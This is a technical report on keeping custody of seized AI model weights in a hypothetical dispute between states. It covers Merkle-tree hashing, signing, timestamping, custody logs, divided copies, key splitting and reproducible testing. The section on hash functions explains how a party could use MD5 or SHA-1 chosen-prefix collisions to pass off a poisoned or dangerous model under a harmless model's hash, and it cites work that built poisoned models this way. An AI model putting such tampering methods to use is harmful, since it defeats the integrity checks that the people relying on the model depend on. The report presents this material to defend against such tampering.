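1. The clerk lines up the shards in manifest order and cuts the 2 TB into chunks of 4 MiB, or 4,194,304 bytes. Dividing 2,000,000,000,000 by 4,194,304 gives 476,837.2, so there are 476,838 chunks, the last of them only partly full.
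2. Each chunk c_i gets a hash, called a leaf: ℓ_i = H(0 ‖ c_i).
3. The clerk joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: p = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). A hash left over at the end of a row moves up unchanged.
4. The clerk repeats this on each new row until one hash remains, the root R.

The leading 0 and 1 prevent a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as a chunk of data. Each round halves the number of hashes, and since 476,838 lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), the tree is 19 levels deep.

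To prove that one chunk belongs to the model, the seizing party hands over the chunk and the 19 hashes it is combined with on the way up, one at each level (32 bytes each, 608 bytes in total). The recipient hashes the chunk, combines the result with the 19 hashes in order and checks that the final hash is R. An outsider can therefore check a piece of the file without receiving the rest, and a 4 MiB chunk of a trillion-parameter model contains only about two million weights, too few to run it.

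The tree also helps locate damage. If two laboratories get different roots, they compare the two hashes just below the root, follow the one that differs, and repeat this down the tree. After 19 steps they reach a bad chunk, and they can replace that 4 MiB instead of copying all 2 TB again.

Chunk proofs might suggest an easy way to check the whole file, namely to test a random sample. If somebody changed a fraction q of the chunks, then n random chunks include at least one changed chunk with probability

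1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the chunks have changed, a random sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one changed chunk. The sample totals 1.9 GB, about a thousandth of the file, so this is a quick test for widespread changes. Ordinary further training changes nearly every chunk, so a sample of two or three would detect it.

The same 459 chunks are much less likely to reveal careful tampering that changes only one chunk. They include the altered chunk with a probability of 459/476,838, or about 0.1%. To get back to 99%, the checker would have to examine 472,070 chunks, nearly all of them. An edit confined to one chunk can still cover two million weights, and an accused state would surely point this out.

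Anyone who holds a full copy should therefore recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one. This comparison reveals any change. At 1 GB per second the calculation takes 33 minutes, and several processors can share the chunks. A laboratory has to read the whole file anyway before it can run the model. Random samples are worth using only where the seizing party won't let the checker read the whole file.

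### Signing the root

The clerk writes R, T and the file hashes into the manifest M, calculates d = H(M), and signs d with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which only a holder of the private key can produce. Changing any byte of the weights would change the root R, and therefore M and d, so the signature covers all of the weights.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, describes much the same arrangement for commercial models. An OMS signature file contains a list of all the files with their hashes and one signature over the entire list. The signature is detached, meaning it is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights. A seizing party could use this format unchanged and keep the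 tensor hashes and the tree in an extra file on the list.

A signature on the manifest identifies who vouches for it. But officials of the seizing party can sign anything, so their signature does not prove that the contents are genuine or that they signed on the stated day.

### Why MD5 and SHA-1 are unsafe here

*Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes several kinds of resistance to attack. A hash function has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, and second preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find another input with the same hash as a given one. Finding a collision is much easier than finding a second preimage, because the attacker chooses both files.

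Police normally hash a file that a suspect made. To swap it unnoticed, the police would need a different file with the same hash, and no published attack can produce one, even for MD5. For this reason, SWGDE still accepts MD5 and SHA-1 for checking integrity if the examiner stores the hash securely, although it recommends that everyone move to the newer SHA-2 and SHA-3. Schneier conceded that a draft of this position was technically correct in *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018* (2018).

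The argument fails when a party to the dispute controls the file before anyone hashes it. In the covert version of the invented case, the seizing party could prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash. It could have a neutral expert examine the harmless one and record its hash, then send the dangerous one to the laboratories, where it would pass every check. In the inspection version, the hosts control the file until the inspectors hash it, so they could prepare a harmless model with the same hash, produce it after the accusation and claim that the inspectors had swapped the files.

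The technique for this is a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different beginnings, calculates a short filler for each so that the hash function reaches the same internal state, and adds the same ending to both. A 2 TB file has plenty of room for the filler, for example among weights that hardly affect the output. *Seeing Is Not Always Believing* (2023) applied MD5 collisions to AI models and produced poisoned models with the same MD5 hashes as clean ones. It recommends abandoning MD5 for checking model integrity.

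Leurent and Peyrin reported the first practical chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. In their summary, reproduced in Schneier's *New SHA-1 Attack* (2020), they put the price at about $45,000 on rented graphics processors. Their actual attack took two months on 900 processors and cost $75,000, which no government would find expensive. The cost was higher partly because they wasted some time in preparation.

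ISO/IEC 27037 gives MD5 as an example, but that choice was already out of date when the standard was published. Eight years earlier, NIST (2004) had reported that researchers had announced a way to break MD5.

| Function | Known collisions | Status with NIST |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Practical since 2004 | Not among the approved functions |
| SHA-1 | Practical since 2017, chosen-prefix since 2020 | Ruled out for new signatures and timestamps; complete phase-out by 31 December 2030 |
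| SHA-256 (SHA-2 family) | None known | Approved, 128 bits of collision strength |
| SHA3-256 (SHA-3 family) | None known | Approved, 128 bits of collision strength |

The SHA-1 entry combines two decisions. NIST (2022) maintains an earlier instruction that federal agencies stop using SHA-1 for signatures, timestamps and anything else that depends on collision resistance. NIST's announcement retiring SHA-1, last updated in April 2026, sets the 2030 deadline for the remaining uses. A draft of NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) would still let people check old SHA-1 signatures after that date, which matters for a dossier that includes older records.

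A strength of 128 bits means that finding a collision takes about 2^128 operations. Leurent and Peyrin needed about 2^63.4 for SHA-1, so at their price per operation a SHA-256 collision would cost around 10^24 dollars. SHA-256 is slightly weaker against second preimages when the input is very long, but a 2 TB file still has about 221 bits of protection by NIST's formula.

Someone may still find a flaw in SHA-256 during a dispute that lasts for decades. *An Online Algorithm for Generating Fractal Hash Chains* (Bradford and Ray, 2018) describes using at least three hash functions, in case one fails, as standard forensic practice. SHA-256 and SHA3-256 make a sensible pair because they have different internal designs. A third could be the accused state's own national standard, such as China's SM3 or Russia's Streebog, so that its experts can't object that all the algorithms came from their rival.

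### Who witnesses the first hash

Four kinds of witness could date the first hash.

A timestamping authority is the quickest option. Under RFC 3161, an internet protocol from 2001, the clerk sends the authority a hash of the signed manifest. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. It never receives the manifest or the weights. The token proves that the manifest existed by the stated time, provided that the authority is honest and its clock is right. An accused state will not trust an authority on its rival's territory, but tokens cost almost nothing, and a clerk can collect them from authorities in five countries in a minute.

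A public log depends less on any one organisation's honesty. The operator can only add entries to it, and the entries form a Merkle tree of their own. Outsiders keep copies of the log's earlier roots, so inserting a backdated entry would produce a root that contradicts their copies. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, runs such a log for software. Governments could instead keep the record on a distributed ledger with no single operator, but dating one hash hardly requires a blockchain. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) cites reviews in which many blockchain schemes for custody never got past the laboratory.

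A neutral body, such as a treaty secretariat or a third state's embassy, can record circumstances that a machine can't, for instance who delivered the hash and what they said about it. Its officials can also testify later.

The accused state's countersignature is the strongest of the four, but it is realistically obtainable only in the inspection version of the case. The hosts and the inspectors each calculate the root from the server, compare the two values and sign the same sheet. If the sheet reads "a file with this root was on server X at 14:20 UTC", it fixes the place as well as the contents, and the hosts can no longer claim that the file came from somewhere else. Hosts will worry that signing looks like a confession, so the sheet can state that a signature implies nothing about who trained the model or whether the training broke the agreement. If the hosts still refuse, the inspectors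 should record the refusal and get their timestamps before leaving the building.

A timestamp sets only the latest possible date for the manifest. Bradford and Ray point out that widely distributed public data can set the earliest. A manifest that quotes that morning's stock market closing prices cannot be older than those prices. Together, the prices and the timestamp show that the clerk completed the manifest within a few hours, although the weights it describes may be much older.

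In the covert version, the seizing party can publish the root without releasing the file. This commits it to that file, since it can't later present a different one under the same root, and nobody can reconstruct any weights from the root's 32 bytes. Publishing the root is especially useful before the two sides agree on test questions, because a root that predates the questions proves that nobody trained the model to fail them.

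There is a catch for the intelligence service, though. A developer that keeps hashes of its own files could recognise a published file hash and learn exactly which file somebody had copied. The service can avoid this by publishing

C = H(r ‖ R)

where r is a random 256-bit number that it keeps secret. C reveals nothing about R until the service discloses r, and then anyone can check the calculation.

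A state could commit fraud with hidden commitments by publishing 50 of them for 50 doctored models and later disclosing only the most damaging one. Having a neutral body register every commitment under a case number would expose this. The accused state should ask how many commitments its rival made and insist on an account of the undisclosed ones.

For the period before the first hash, SWGDE relies on technical and procedural controls during collection. A covert operation has few controls that an outsider can examine, so a reference hash is the better remedy.

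### Signatures that developers made themselves

Google (2025) argues for signing models because weights are an "uninspectable collection", so users can't see tampering for themselves. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of Sigstore's signing software in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the specification, reports that two large sites for distributing models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it. The software was still labelled "Alpha" in October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

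Work on extensions has continued into 2026. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that sets internet standards, covers signatures on compressed weights as well as full-precision ones. This would help an examiner because compression changes every hash. The draft would also tie signing keys to particular running copies of a model, which comes close to the attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun found missing. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let signers add the training data sources and the hardware used. A signed statement about hardware could help show whether a developer broke a limit on training.

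A secret model that breaks an agreement will not appear in a public catalogue, but the developer may sign it internally to protect against tampering. If the covert team copies the signature file along with the weights, and the signature verifies under a public key that the developer has used for its open releases, the seizing party has strong evidence of origin, because a forger would need the developer's private key. Signature files therefore belong on the list of things to copy. They are only a few kilobytes, so copying them takes almost no time.

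A signature is evidence against the developer only if someone independent tied the key to that developer before the seizure. OMS allows company certificates, bare keys and self-signed certificates, and the seizing party could make a self-signed certificate in the developer's name in seconds. With Sigstore, another method, the signer logs in with an existing account, and the person checking the signature must specify the claimed identity and the provider that confirmed it. Sigstore's public log records when the signature was made.

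The accused state's best answer would be that the intruders stole the signing key while copying the weights. This is plausible because the key and the weights may be on the same network, but a log entry or timestamp from before the intrusion refutes it.

### Treaty records of weights

An agreement could require reference hashes instead of relying on developers' habits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme in which firmware on AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could train on unrecorded ones. Shavit designed the scheme to check training runs, but the snapshots could also confirm where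 a seized file came from.

The comparison would require a map from chips to tensors before any hashes could match, because each chip holds only part of a large model, arranged for fast arithmetic. Occasional snapshots will also usually miss the exact training step at which the developer saved a file. An inspector could rerun the training from the nearest snapshot, but the result may differ slightly because parallel chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

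Later work considers other places for the recorder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assesses both security features inside chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. A device that both sides built and inspected might be easier to trust than firmware from a manufacturer in one of the two countries.

A simpler clause would suit seized weights better. Each developer above a certain size would register R and T for every checkpoint it saves, hidden behind a random number as above, and would have to disclose the random numbers if a dispute arose. A run with 300 checkpoints needs 300 commitments of 32 bytes, or 9.6 kB. The clause reveals no weights and needs no new hardware, but it depends on developers to register honestly.

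### What a match and a mismatch mean

If the first hash matches a reference hash, nobody altered the file between when it was copied and when it was first hashed. The match is weaker evidence of where the file was obtained if the developer has published the model, since anyone could have downloaded the same file.

Matches also depend on accurate labels. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, required every checkpoint's weights to be hashed before use. The hashes showed that a widely mirrored version of Pythia-2.8B, a public research model, had the same weights as a sister model trained on deduplicated data. A researcher who relied on the two models' names would have compared a model with itself. A treaty register could contain the same kind of mistake without anyone being dishonest.

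A file's description can also be wrong even when its hash matches. Vela and Pellicer built a forensic system that identifies network attacks and hashes its certified model so that nobody can change it between validation and use. They then discovered that their certification process had always trained a model that only separated normal traffic from attacks, when it should have distinguished several kinds of attack. The faulty model's hash would still have matched every time. Similarly, a registered hash can confirm which file a developer declared even if the declared size or purpose is false.

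A mismatch has many innocent explanations. The seized file may be a different checkpoint, or the developer may have trained the model slightly further after registering it. The team may have recovered the file from computer memory or from incomplete traffic. Somebody may have repackaged it, which the tensor hashes would show. Misconduct by either side could also explain the mismatch. The seizing party may have altered the file, or the developer may have registered a harmless decoy and left the real model unregistered.

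Suppose that the developer saved 300 checkpoints and registered three, and that a genuine copy is equally likely to come from any of them. It then fails to match 99% of the time, while a forgery fails practically always. In the notation of Bayes' rule, with G for genuine and F for forged,

Pr(mismatch | G) / Pr(mismatch | F) = 0.99 / 1 = 0.99

so the mismatch hardly changes the odds. A match under the same register would be close to decisive, because a forger has practically no chance of producing one. If the developer had registered all 300, a mismatch on a clean copy would count heavily against the seizing party, unless there were signs that the developer had deceived the register. An innocent state thus has its own reason to want complete registration.

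Researchers on software piracy have developed a different kind of hash, which stays nearly the same after light changes such as fine-tuning, to judge how close two models are when their exact hashes differ. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) reviews one method that detected over 98% of pirated models and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. A false-positive rate of 3% is acceptable for choosing which models to examine, but far too high for an accusation between states. When no reference hash matches, examiners have to compare the models' weights and behaviour.

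## Moving, storing and dividing the copy

A signed record of every safe and courier is worth keeping even though a hash witnessed on the day of copying lets anyone detect a later change to the weights. The hash doesn't show who has read or copied the file since then, or who is responsible if the file changes. Vela and Pellicer treat detecting an alteration and attributing responsibility for it as separate problems. *CUSTOS* (2026), a proposal for making secure networks easier to investigate, also points out that hashes and signatures alone do not make evidence admissible under US rules, and that the rules for authenticating electronic records require a qualified person to certify them.

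Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 27037 covers the chain of custody, and Annex B covers the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notes in its teaching material that these guidelines cover only the initial handling of digital evidence. A dispute between states may last for years after that, so the seizing party also needs rules for storage, handovers and eventual destruction.

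### Seals, storage and working copies

The team should copy the weights to at least two new drives, because one failed drive could otherwise end the case. Each drive goes into a numbered tamper-evident bag, and the officers who close it sign and photograph the seal. *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics* (D'Anna, Puntarello and colleagues, 2023), a review of the forensic literature, calls inadequate packaging probably the biggest problem with custody.

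Seals and hashes protect against different things. If someone opens the bag, copies the drive and puts it back unchanged, every hash will still match, and only the broken seal will reveal the intrusion. A capable intelligence service may be able to replace a seal convincingly, so the team should also encrypt the drives.

D'Anna and colleagues define a sample as in custody while an authorised custodian physically holds it in a secure place that only authorised people can enter. If a safe has two locks and a different officer holds each key, one careless or bribed officer can't open it alone. But this gives the accused state little assurance if both officers work for the same government, which can order them to open the safe together. The arrangement is much stronger if the second key holder comes from a treaty secretariat or a neutral embassy.

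Police already have procedures for removing evidence from storage. *Digital Evidence Bag Selection for P2P Network Investigation* (2014) describes how the collecting officer seals and signs the bag at the scene, the laboratory's evidence store checks it in, and an analyst checks it out and logs any change, such as a sample cut from a fibre. Digital evidence doesn't need to be cut, so two officers can check out the master drive, make a working copy, compare the hashes and return the master under a new seal. The working copy gets its own number and log entry.

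Stored drives deteriorate. Flash memory can slowly lose its charge without power, and hard disks can jam or develop unreadable areas. The evidence store should therefore keep the copies on two kinds of media in two buildings, recalculate the root hash every year and log any repair.

*Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (2025), which covers how organisations handle police requests for data, treats destruction as part of managing evidence, along with storage, transport and chain of custody. It notes that whether destruction is needed depends on the jurisdiction. For weights, officers can erase the encryption key and shred the drive in front of witnesses, who sign a certificate recording the drive's serial number. The certificate is evidence that the drive was destroyed, but someone could still have kept another copy. Laboratories should destroy their working copies once the parties have finished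 with the results. The seizing party should keep the master until the accused state agrees in writing to its destruction, because destroying it earlier would look like hiding something.

### The fields of a custody record

The most detailed template is a European specification for a different kind of evidence. The European Committee for Standardization published *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (CEN/TS 18053) in two parts in September 2024. It covers the digital record that accompanies chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) samples from the scene to the laboratory. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years.

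The table combines its fields with the shorter list that the US National Institute of Justice gives to police. The last row was added for model weights.

| Field | What to record | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Unique identifier, description and condition | Drive W-01, serial number, 2 TB, undamaged |
| Collection | Who collected it, when and where | Inspector A, 3 March, 14:20 UTC, server X |
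| Transfer | Place, time and reason | Departure airport, 17:05, flight to the evidence store |
| People | Name, role and organisation of giver and receiver, with contact details | Inspector A, courier B |
| Acknowledgement | When each confirmed the details, and when the receiver accepted custody | 17:03, 17:04 and 17:05 |
| Package | Type, size, weight, photographs and carrying instructions | Padded case, keep dry |
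| Seal | Who applied it, when and for which mission, with photographs | Seal 4471, Inspector A |
| Changes | Anything done to the item, by whom and why | None |
| Contents | Root hash of the files, and who witnessed it | R, signed by hosts and inspectors |

*Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* requires each item to have exactly one custodian at any time, and custody passes only when both giver and receiver acknowledge the record. The specification sets no limit on transfers but recommends keeping them few. It allows an organisation's logo to replace a custodian's photograph for security reasons. An intelligence service would probably want to replace names with code numbers as well. It could give a neutral body a sealed list of the real names, so that someone could later identify an officer and question them in private.

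The specification ranks handover failures in four levels of severity. The most serious is a package that does not match its record, for example because the seal is broken, and only at this level does the package itself count as compromised. Errors about the custodians rank second, errors about the mission third, and a timeout, when nobody completes the handover in the set period, last. This order suits a soil sample, which a stranger could contaminate through a torn bag. If the first hash of the weights was witnessed, the store can check them for tampering within an hour by recalculating the root. An unauthorised custodian is a greater worry than tampering, because he may have copied the drive, and no calculation can rule that out.

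The log itself also needs protection against rewriting. The specification recommends a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, to track changes of custodian. Reviews that Vela and Pellicer cite found little benefit in such systems when the custodian is also the party that has to prove the evidence intact. A cheaper method is to link the entries with hashes:

e_k = H(e_{k−1} ‖ record_k)

where record_k is the latest entry and e_{k−1} is the value from the entry before it. If the seizing party sends the newest value to a neutral embassy every evening, it can't later delete or reword an old entry without changing every value after it. It could still write a false entry on the day, or leave something out.

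### A gap of eleven hours

Suppose the log for drive W-01 contains these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Given by | Received by | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:20 | Copying ends at the data centre; inspectors seal the drive | n/a | Inspector A | 4471 applied |
| 3 March, 17:05 | Handover for the flight | Inspector A | Courier B | 4471 intact |
| 3 March, 21:40 | Courier lands and hands over the bag for the night | Courier B | No signature | Not recorded |
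| 4 March, 08:40 | Check-in at the evidence store | No signature | Storekeeper C | 4471 intact |
| 4 March, 10:15 | Check-out to calculate the root and make a working copy | Storekeeper C | Analyst D | 4471 cut |
| 4 March, 12:30 | Return to the safe | Analyst D | Storekeeper C | 4472 applied |

Nobody signed for the drive between 21:40 and 08:40. How much this gap weakens the chain of custody depends mainly on whether someone outside the seizing party witnessed the first hash before or after it.

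If the hosts and inspectors both signed the root at 14:20, and the analyst gets the same root the next morning, the bits have not changed, no matter who had the bag overnight. Bradford and Ray call a record of handling and access a "classic" chain of custody, and define a digital chain as preserved information showing that specific data was in a particular state at a given time. The missing signature breaks the classic chain but not the digital one.

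The eleven-hour gap still does some harm, because it is long enough to copy an unencrypted drive many times over. *Cadena de Custodia y Sistemas de Infraestructura Crítica* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that after a break in custody there may not be enough information to show that an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability was not compromised. The early hash settles integrity, but it can't show whether anyone copied the model. If the model appears on the internet a year later, the seizing party will be unable to rule out its own courier as the source of the leak.

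The root also covers only the files in the manifest. If the team had seized a laptop, someone could have added a download history or changed the file times overnight without altering the weights. A witnessed hash of the whole forensic image, made before the gap, would reveal those changes, but it would not protect fingerprints on the case.

If nobody calculated a hash until 10:15 on 4 March, later checks would show only that the file has not changed since 10:15, and the accused state could still claim that somebody swapped it during the night. The seizing party would gain little by proving that the gap lasted only two hours, because exchanging the drive for one prepared in advance takes minutes. Retraining the model would also fit into the gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Training a trillion-parameter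 model on ten million tokens of dangerous material would therefore take 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A cluster of 256 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about ten minutes, though loading and saving the file might well take longer.

The intact seal is some evidence against a swap. Its weight depends on how hard the seal is to forge, and the accused state will note that its rival supplied the seal. D'Anna and colleagues explain that in a criminal trial the defence can try to have evidence excluded if the prosecution can't show an unbroken chain. They also report that only breaks within the custody period matter, so the parties have to agree on when the chain began, and the accused state will want it to begin at the server.

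When staff discover a gap, they should enter it in the log with the date of discovery. They should not fill in the missing signature from memory, because that would be forgery. They can then look for independent evidence, such as door records, airport camera footage and a statement from whoever had the bag. Another copy that had left the seizing party's control before the gap would be much better evidence.

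### How chemical-weapons inspectors divide a sample

Chemical inspections provide for such a copy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the hosts normally take each sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence. Inspectors may take samples themselves only if the hosts have agreed in advance. This arrangement makes it harder for the hosts to claim later that the inspectors brought the sample with them. Analysis takes place on site where possible, and the hosts may be present.

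The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A poster from its laboratory, with data up to 2014, describes how inspectors divide a sample into eight portions at the place of collection. One goes to the inspected state as a reference, two are for tests on site, and five stay in reserve for outside laboratories.

| Element | Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW laboratory |
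|---|---|---|
| Splitting at the point of collection | Not specified in the sampling rules | Yes, eight portions in all |
| Portion for the inspected state | Right to keep part of every sample or take duplicates | One portion, as a reference |
| Laboratories outside the site | At least two, if such analysis takes place | At least two, independent and accredited |
| Sealed portions | Not mentioned in the sampling rules | Not mentioned |
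| Unused material | Goes back to the OPCW's secretariat | Not mentioned |

Neither text requires a seal on each portion. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes the OPCW's Director-General responsible for the security, integrity and preservation of samples, and leaves the details to separate procedures. An agreement on AI should therefore specify the seals itself.

Before they leave, the inspectors give the hosts their preliminary findings and a list of the samples and papers they are taking. The hosts' representative countersigns to show that he has taken notice of the contents. This is a useful precedent for the root hash, because it lets hosts sign without admitting anything.

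As of the 2014 poster, inspectors had practised the sampling in exercises, but no state had ever needed a challenge inspection, in which inspectors go to one state because another has made an allegation against it.

### Dividing weights instead of chemicals

Copies of weights are identical, which anyone can confirm by recalculating the root, and testing does not use them up. Chemical portions, by contrast, can differ if the material is unevenly mixed, and testing may use them up, since the usual sample of a highly toxic liquid is only 2.5 ml. Eight copies of the model take up 16 TB. Writing them one after another at 10 Gbit/s takes about three and a half hours, and writing them in parallel takes far less.

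In the inspection version, a host engineer could therefore run the copy command while the inspectors watch, and both sides could check each copy's root and seal the copy. The accused state would keep one copy, another would go to a neutral depository, such as a treaty secretariat's vault, and one would be set aside for each laboratory. The seizing party would keep its master and a spare. Under a modified form of the chemical treaty's return rule, each laboratory would return or destroy its copy and account for every duplicate.

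The sealed copy left with the accused state lets that state's own experts repeat the tests on the agreed file, even if the developer overwrites or deletes the original. If the state later produces a different file and claims that the inspectors copied that one, the claim can be disproved because the file's root will not match the countersigned root. The neutral copy serves as a backup if one party's drive fails or disappears. It can also show that nobody swapped drive W-01 during the eleven-hour overnight gap, even if nobody calculated a hash that day, provided that the depository received its copy directly from the data centre and the copy's root matches that of W-01.

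A covert service can't leave a portion behind, but it can deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral body soon after the operation, perhaps months before its government decides whether to accuse another state. If the government later makes an accusation and it is true, giving the accused state a full copy reveals little, because the developer already has the file. It does show which version the service took, and so perhaps when and from which machine. If the accused state is innocent, it may receive a powerful model it never had.

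Extra copies of a file add no independent evidence of its origin, whereas a chemical inspector who has doubts may be able to take a new sample from the same tank.

### Leaks and access

A leaked model can't be recalled. If the agreement exists because such models are dangerous, the investigation could spread what it was meant to control. The states that host the laboratories would also be tempted by a commercially valuable model, since each would have a rival's expensive product inside its borders.

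If each copy has an independent probability p of leaking in a year, the probability of at least one leak from n copies over t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that a given copy leaks in a year. If p is 1%, one copy kept for five years has about a 5% chance of leaking, and the chance that at least one of six copies leaks is 26%. The six-copy figure assumes independent risks, but the real risks are probably not independent, because one spy service may attack all the laboratories by the same method.

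Full copies nevertheless give the most convincing results. Each laboratory can run the model on its own machines, with its own software, for as long as it likes, and can follow up an odd answer without asking permission. The accused state can hardly blame the results on its rival's equipment. The drawback is that every laboratory then holds an unencrypted, working copy.

Encryption reduces the risk while the copies are in storage. The parties encrypt the model with a key K, give everyone the encrypted file and divide the key among several holders. A standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the key in a curve:

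f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

Here a and b are secret random numbers, and p is now a prime number larger than any possible key. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and calculate K = f(0), but two holders together learn nothing about K.

With five holders (the seizing party, the accused state, the depository and two other states) and three shares needed to unlock the model, neither rival can unlock it alone or prevent the others from doing so. Requiring the accused state's share every time would reassure that state more, but also let it block the tests forever. The choice of the other three holders matters because any two of them could unlock the model with one of the rivals. The parties need to keep at least three shares safe for the whole dispute, or the encrypted evidence becomes useless.

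The machine that creates and divides the key briefly holds the whole key, so both sides must inspect that machine and destroy its memory afterwards. They should also decrypt one copy in front of witnesses and check that it produces R. Otherwise the seizing party could deposit 2 TB of random data, and nobody would notice until someone combined the shares years later. Dividing the key protects a stored model, but a laboratory must decrypt the model before running it on ordinary hardware.

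The most restrictive option is to keep the only unlocked copy at one guarded site and bring the experts there. Four servers with eight 80 GB accelerators each have enough memory to hold the 2 TB of weights. Experts bring their questions, watch the tests and leave with the results. If the guards limit results to 1 GB a day, smuggling out all the weights in those results would take 2,000 days. The site must also search people for drives and keep the servers off any network.

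Supervised access hurts credibility the most. An accused state can claim that the site's servers displayed the right hash and then ran another model, or that its experts had too little time. Getting the same answer twice on those servers establishes repeatability but not reproducibility. Chemical inspectors face a milder form of this conflict when some companies insist on a restricted mode of analysis to protect trade secrets. The OPCW's laboratory warns that this mode may limit the analysts' ability to identify everything in a sample.

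| Arrangement | Exposure to leaks | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies for every laboratory | High, for as long as the laboratories keep them | Low, since each laboratory controls its own tests |
| Encrypted copies with divided keys | Low in storage, high once unlocked | Moderate, since outsiders must trust the key holders and the creation of the key |
| Supervised access at one site | Low if the site is secure | High, since every result depends on the same machines and guards |

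Combining these methods seems better than using any one alone. Every party could hold an encrypted copy, and the key holders could unlock the model only at two guarded sites in different states, each with machines from a different supplier. If each site kept its unlocked copy for three months, the total exposure would be half a copy-year, or a risk of about 0.5% at the assumed rate, leaving aside theft of the key. A result that appeared at both sites would be much harder to blame on doctored servers. In the inspection version, the parties could encrypt the copies before the drives leave the data centre, so that the courier in the log could not read the file he carried.

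## Having independent laboratories repeat the tests

A laboratory that receives one of the divided copies can rerun the seizing party's tests and check whether it reported the results correctly. Since honest laboratories can get different results from the same weights, the laboratories must agree in advance on their settings and on how closely their results must match.

### What the laboratories have to fix

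| Item | What to record | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Root hash, including companion files | The laboratories test different models |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The exact token numbers sent for each question | The model receives a different input |
| Numerical precision | The format of the stored weights and of the calculations | Rounding errors differ |
| Software | Serving program, mathematical libraries and drivers, with versions | Sums run in a different order, and new bugs may appear |
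| Hardware | Accelerator model, and how many share each layer | Sums run in a different order |
| Batch size | How many requests the model processes together | Sums run in a different order |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, limits on unlikely tokens, maximum answer length | Answers vary more or less, or stop early |
| Seeds | The starting number for each series of random choices | The program picks different tokens |

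A prompt template is the standard text and markers that a program puts around a user's question, and it can differ between models. In the tests reported in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the template for Alibaba's Qwen model opened with an instruction giving the model's name and maker, while the DeepSeek template had none. If the seizing party failed to copy the template, the laboratories have to choose one and say so in their reports. They should also switch off any tools and searchable documents, or give every laboratory the same frozen set.

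In ISO's terms, repeating a test on the seizing party's own servers tests only repeatability. A second laboratory can test reproducibility, and it may match every number exactly if it uses the same type of accelerator and the same software. A laboratory that uses another manufacturer's chips and its own serving program can also test reproducibility, but it can expect only close agreement.

The exercise needs both kinds of laboratory, because three laboratories that install the same faulty program may all get the same wrong result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The weights were not at fault, but the bug prevented the program from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

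### Why the same weights can give different text

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. The same question should then always produce the same text, but often it doesn't, for the following reasons:

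1. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the two-byte format bfloat16. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.
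2. The order depends on the batch and the hardware. A model adds up thousands of products to get a single number, and the software divides this work among the accelerator's cores. It chooses the division that suits the chip and the number of requests in the batch.
3. Small differences can change which token comes first. In one pair of runs, Yuan and colleagues saw "know" lead "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.
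4. The model reads its own earlier output before it chooses each new token, so one changed word can redirect the rest of the answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes many engineers' explanation that the second step happens because cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one accelerator and got exactly the same result each time. On a public server, the batch changes with the number of other users, so a user sees unpredictable answers even though each calculation is predictable.

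The older explanation still holds in some cases. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports truly unpredictable results from some, but not all, models compressed to whole-number formats.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, and that preventing rounding differences requires performing calculations in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

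### How large the differences are

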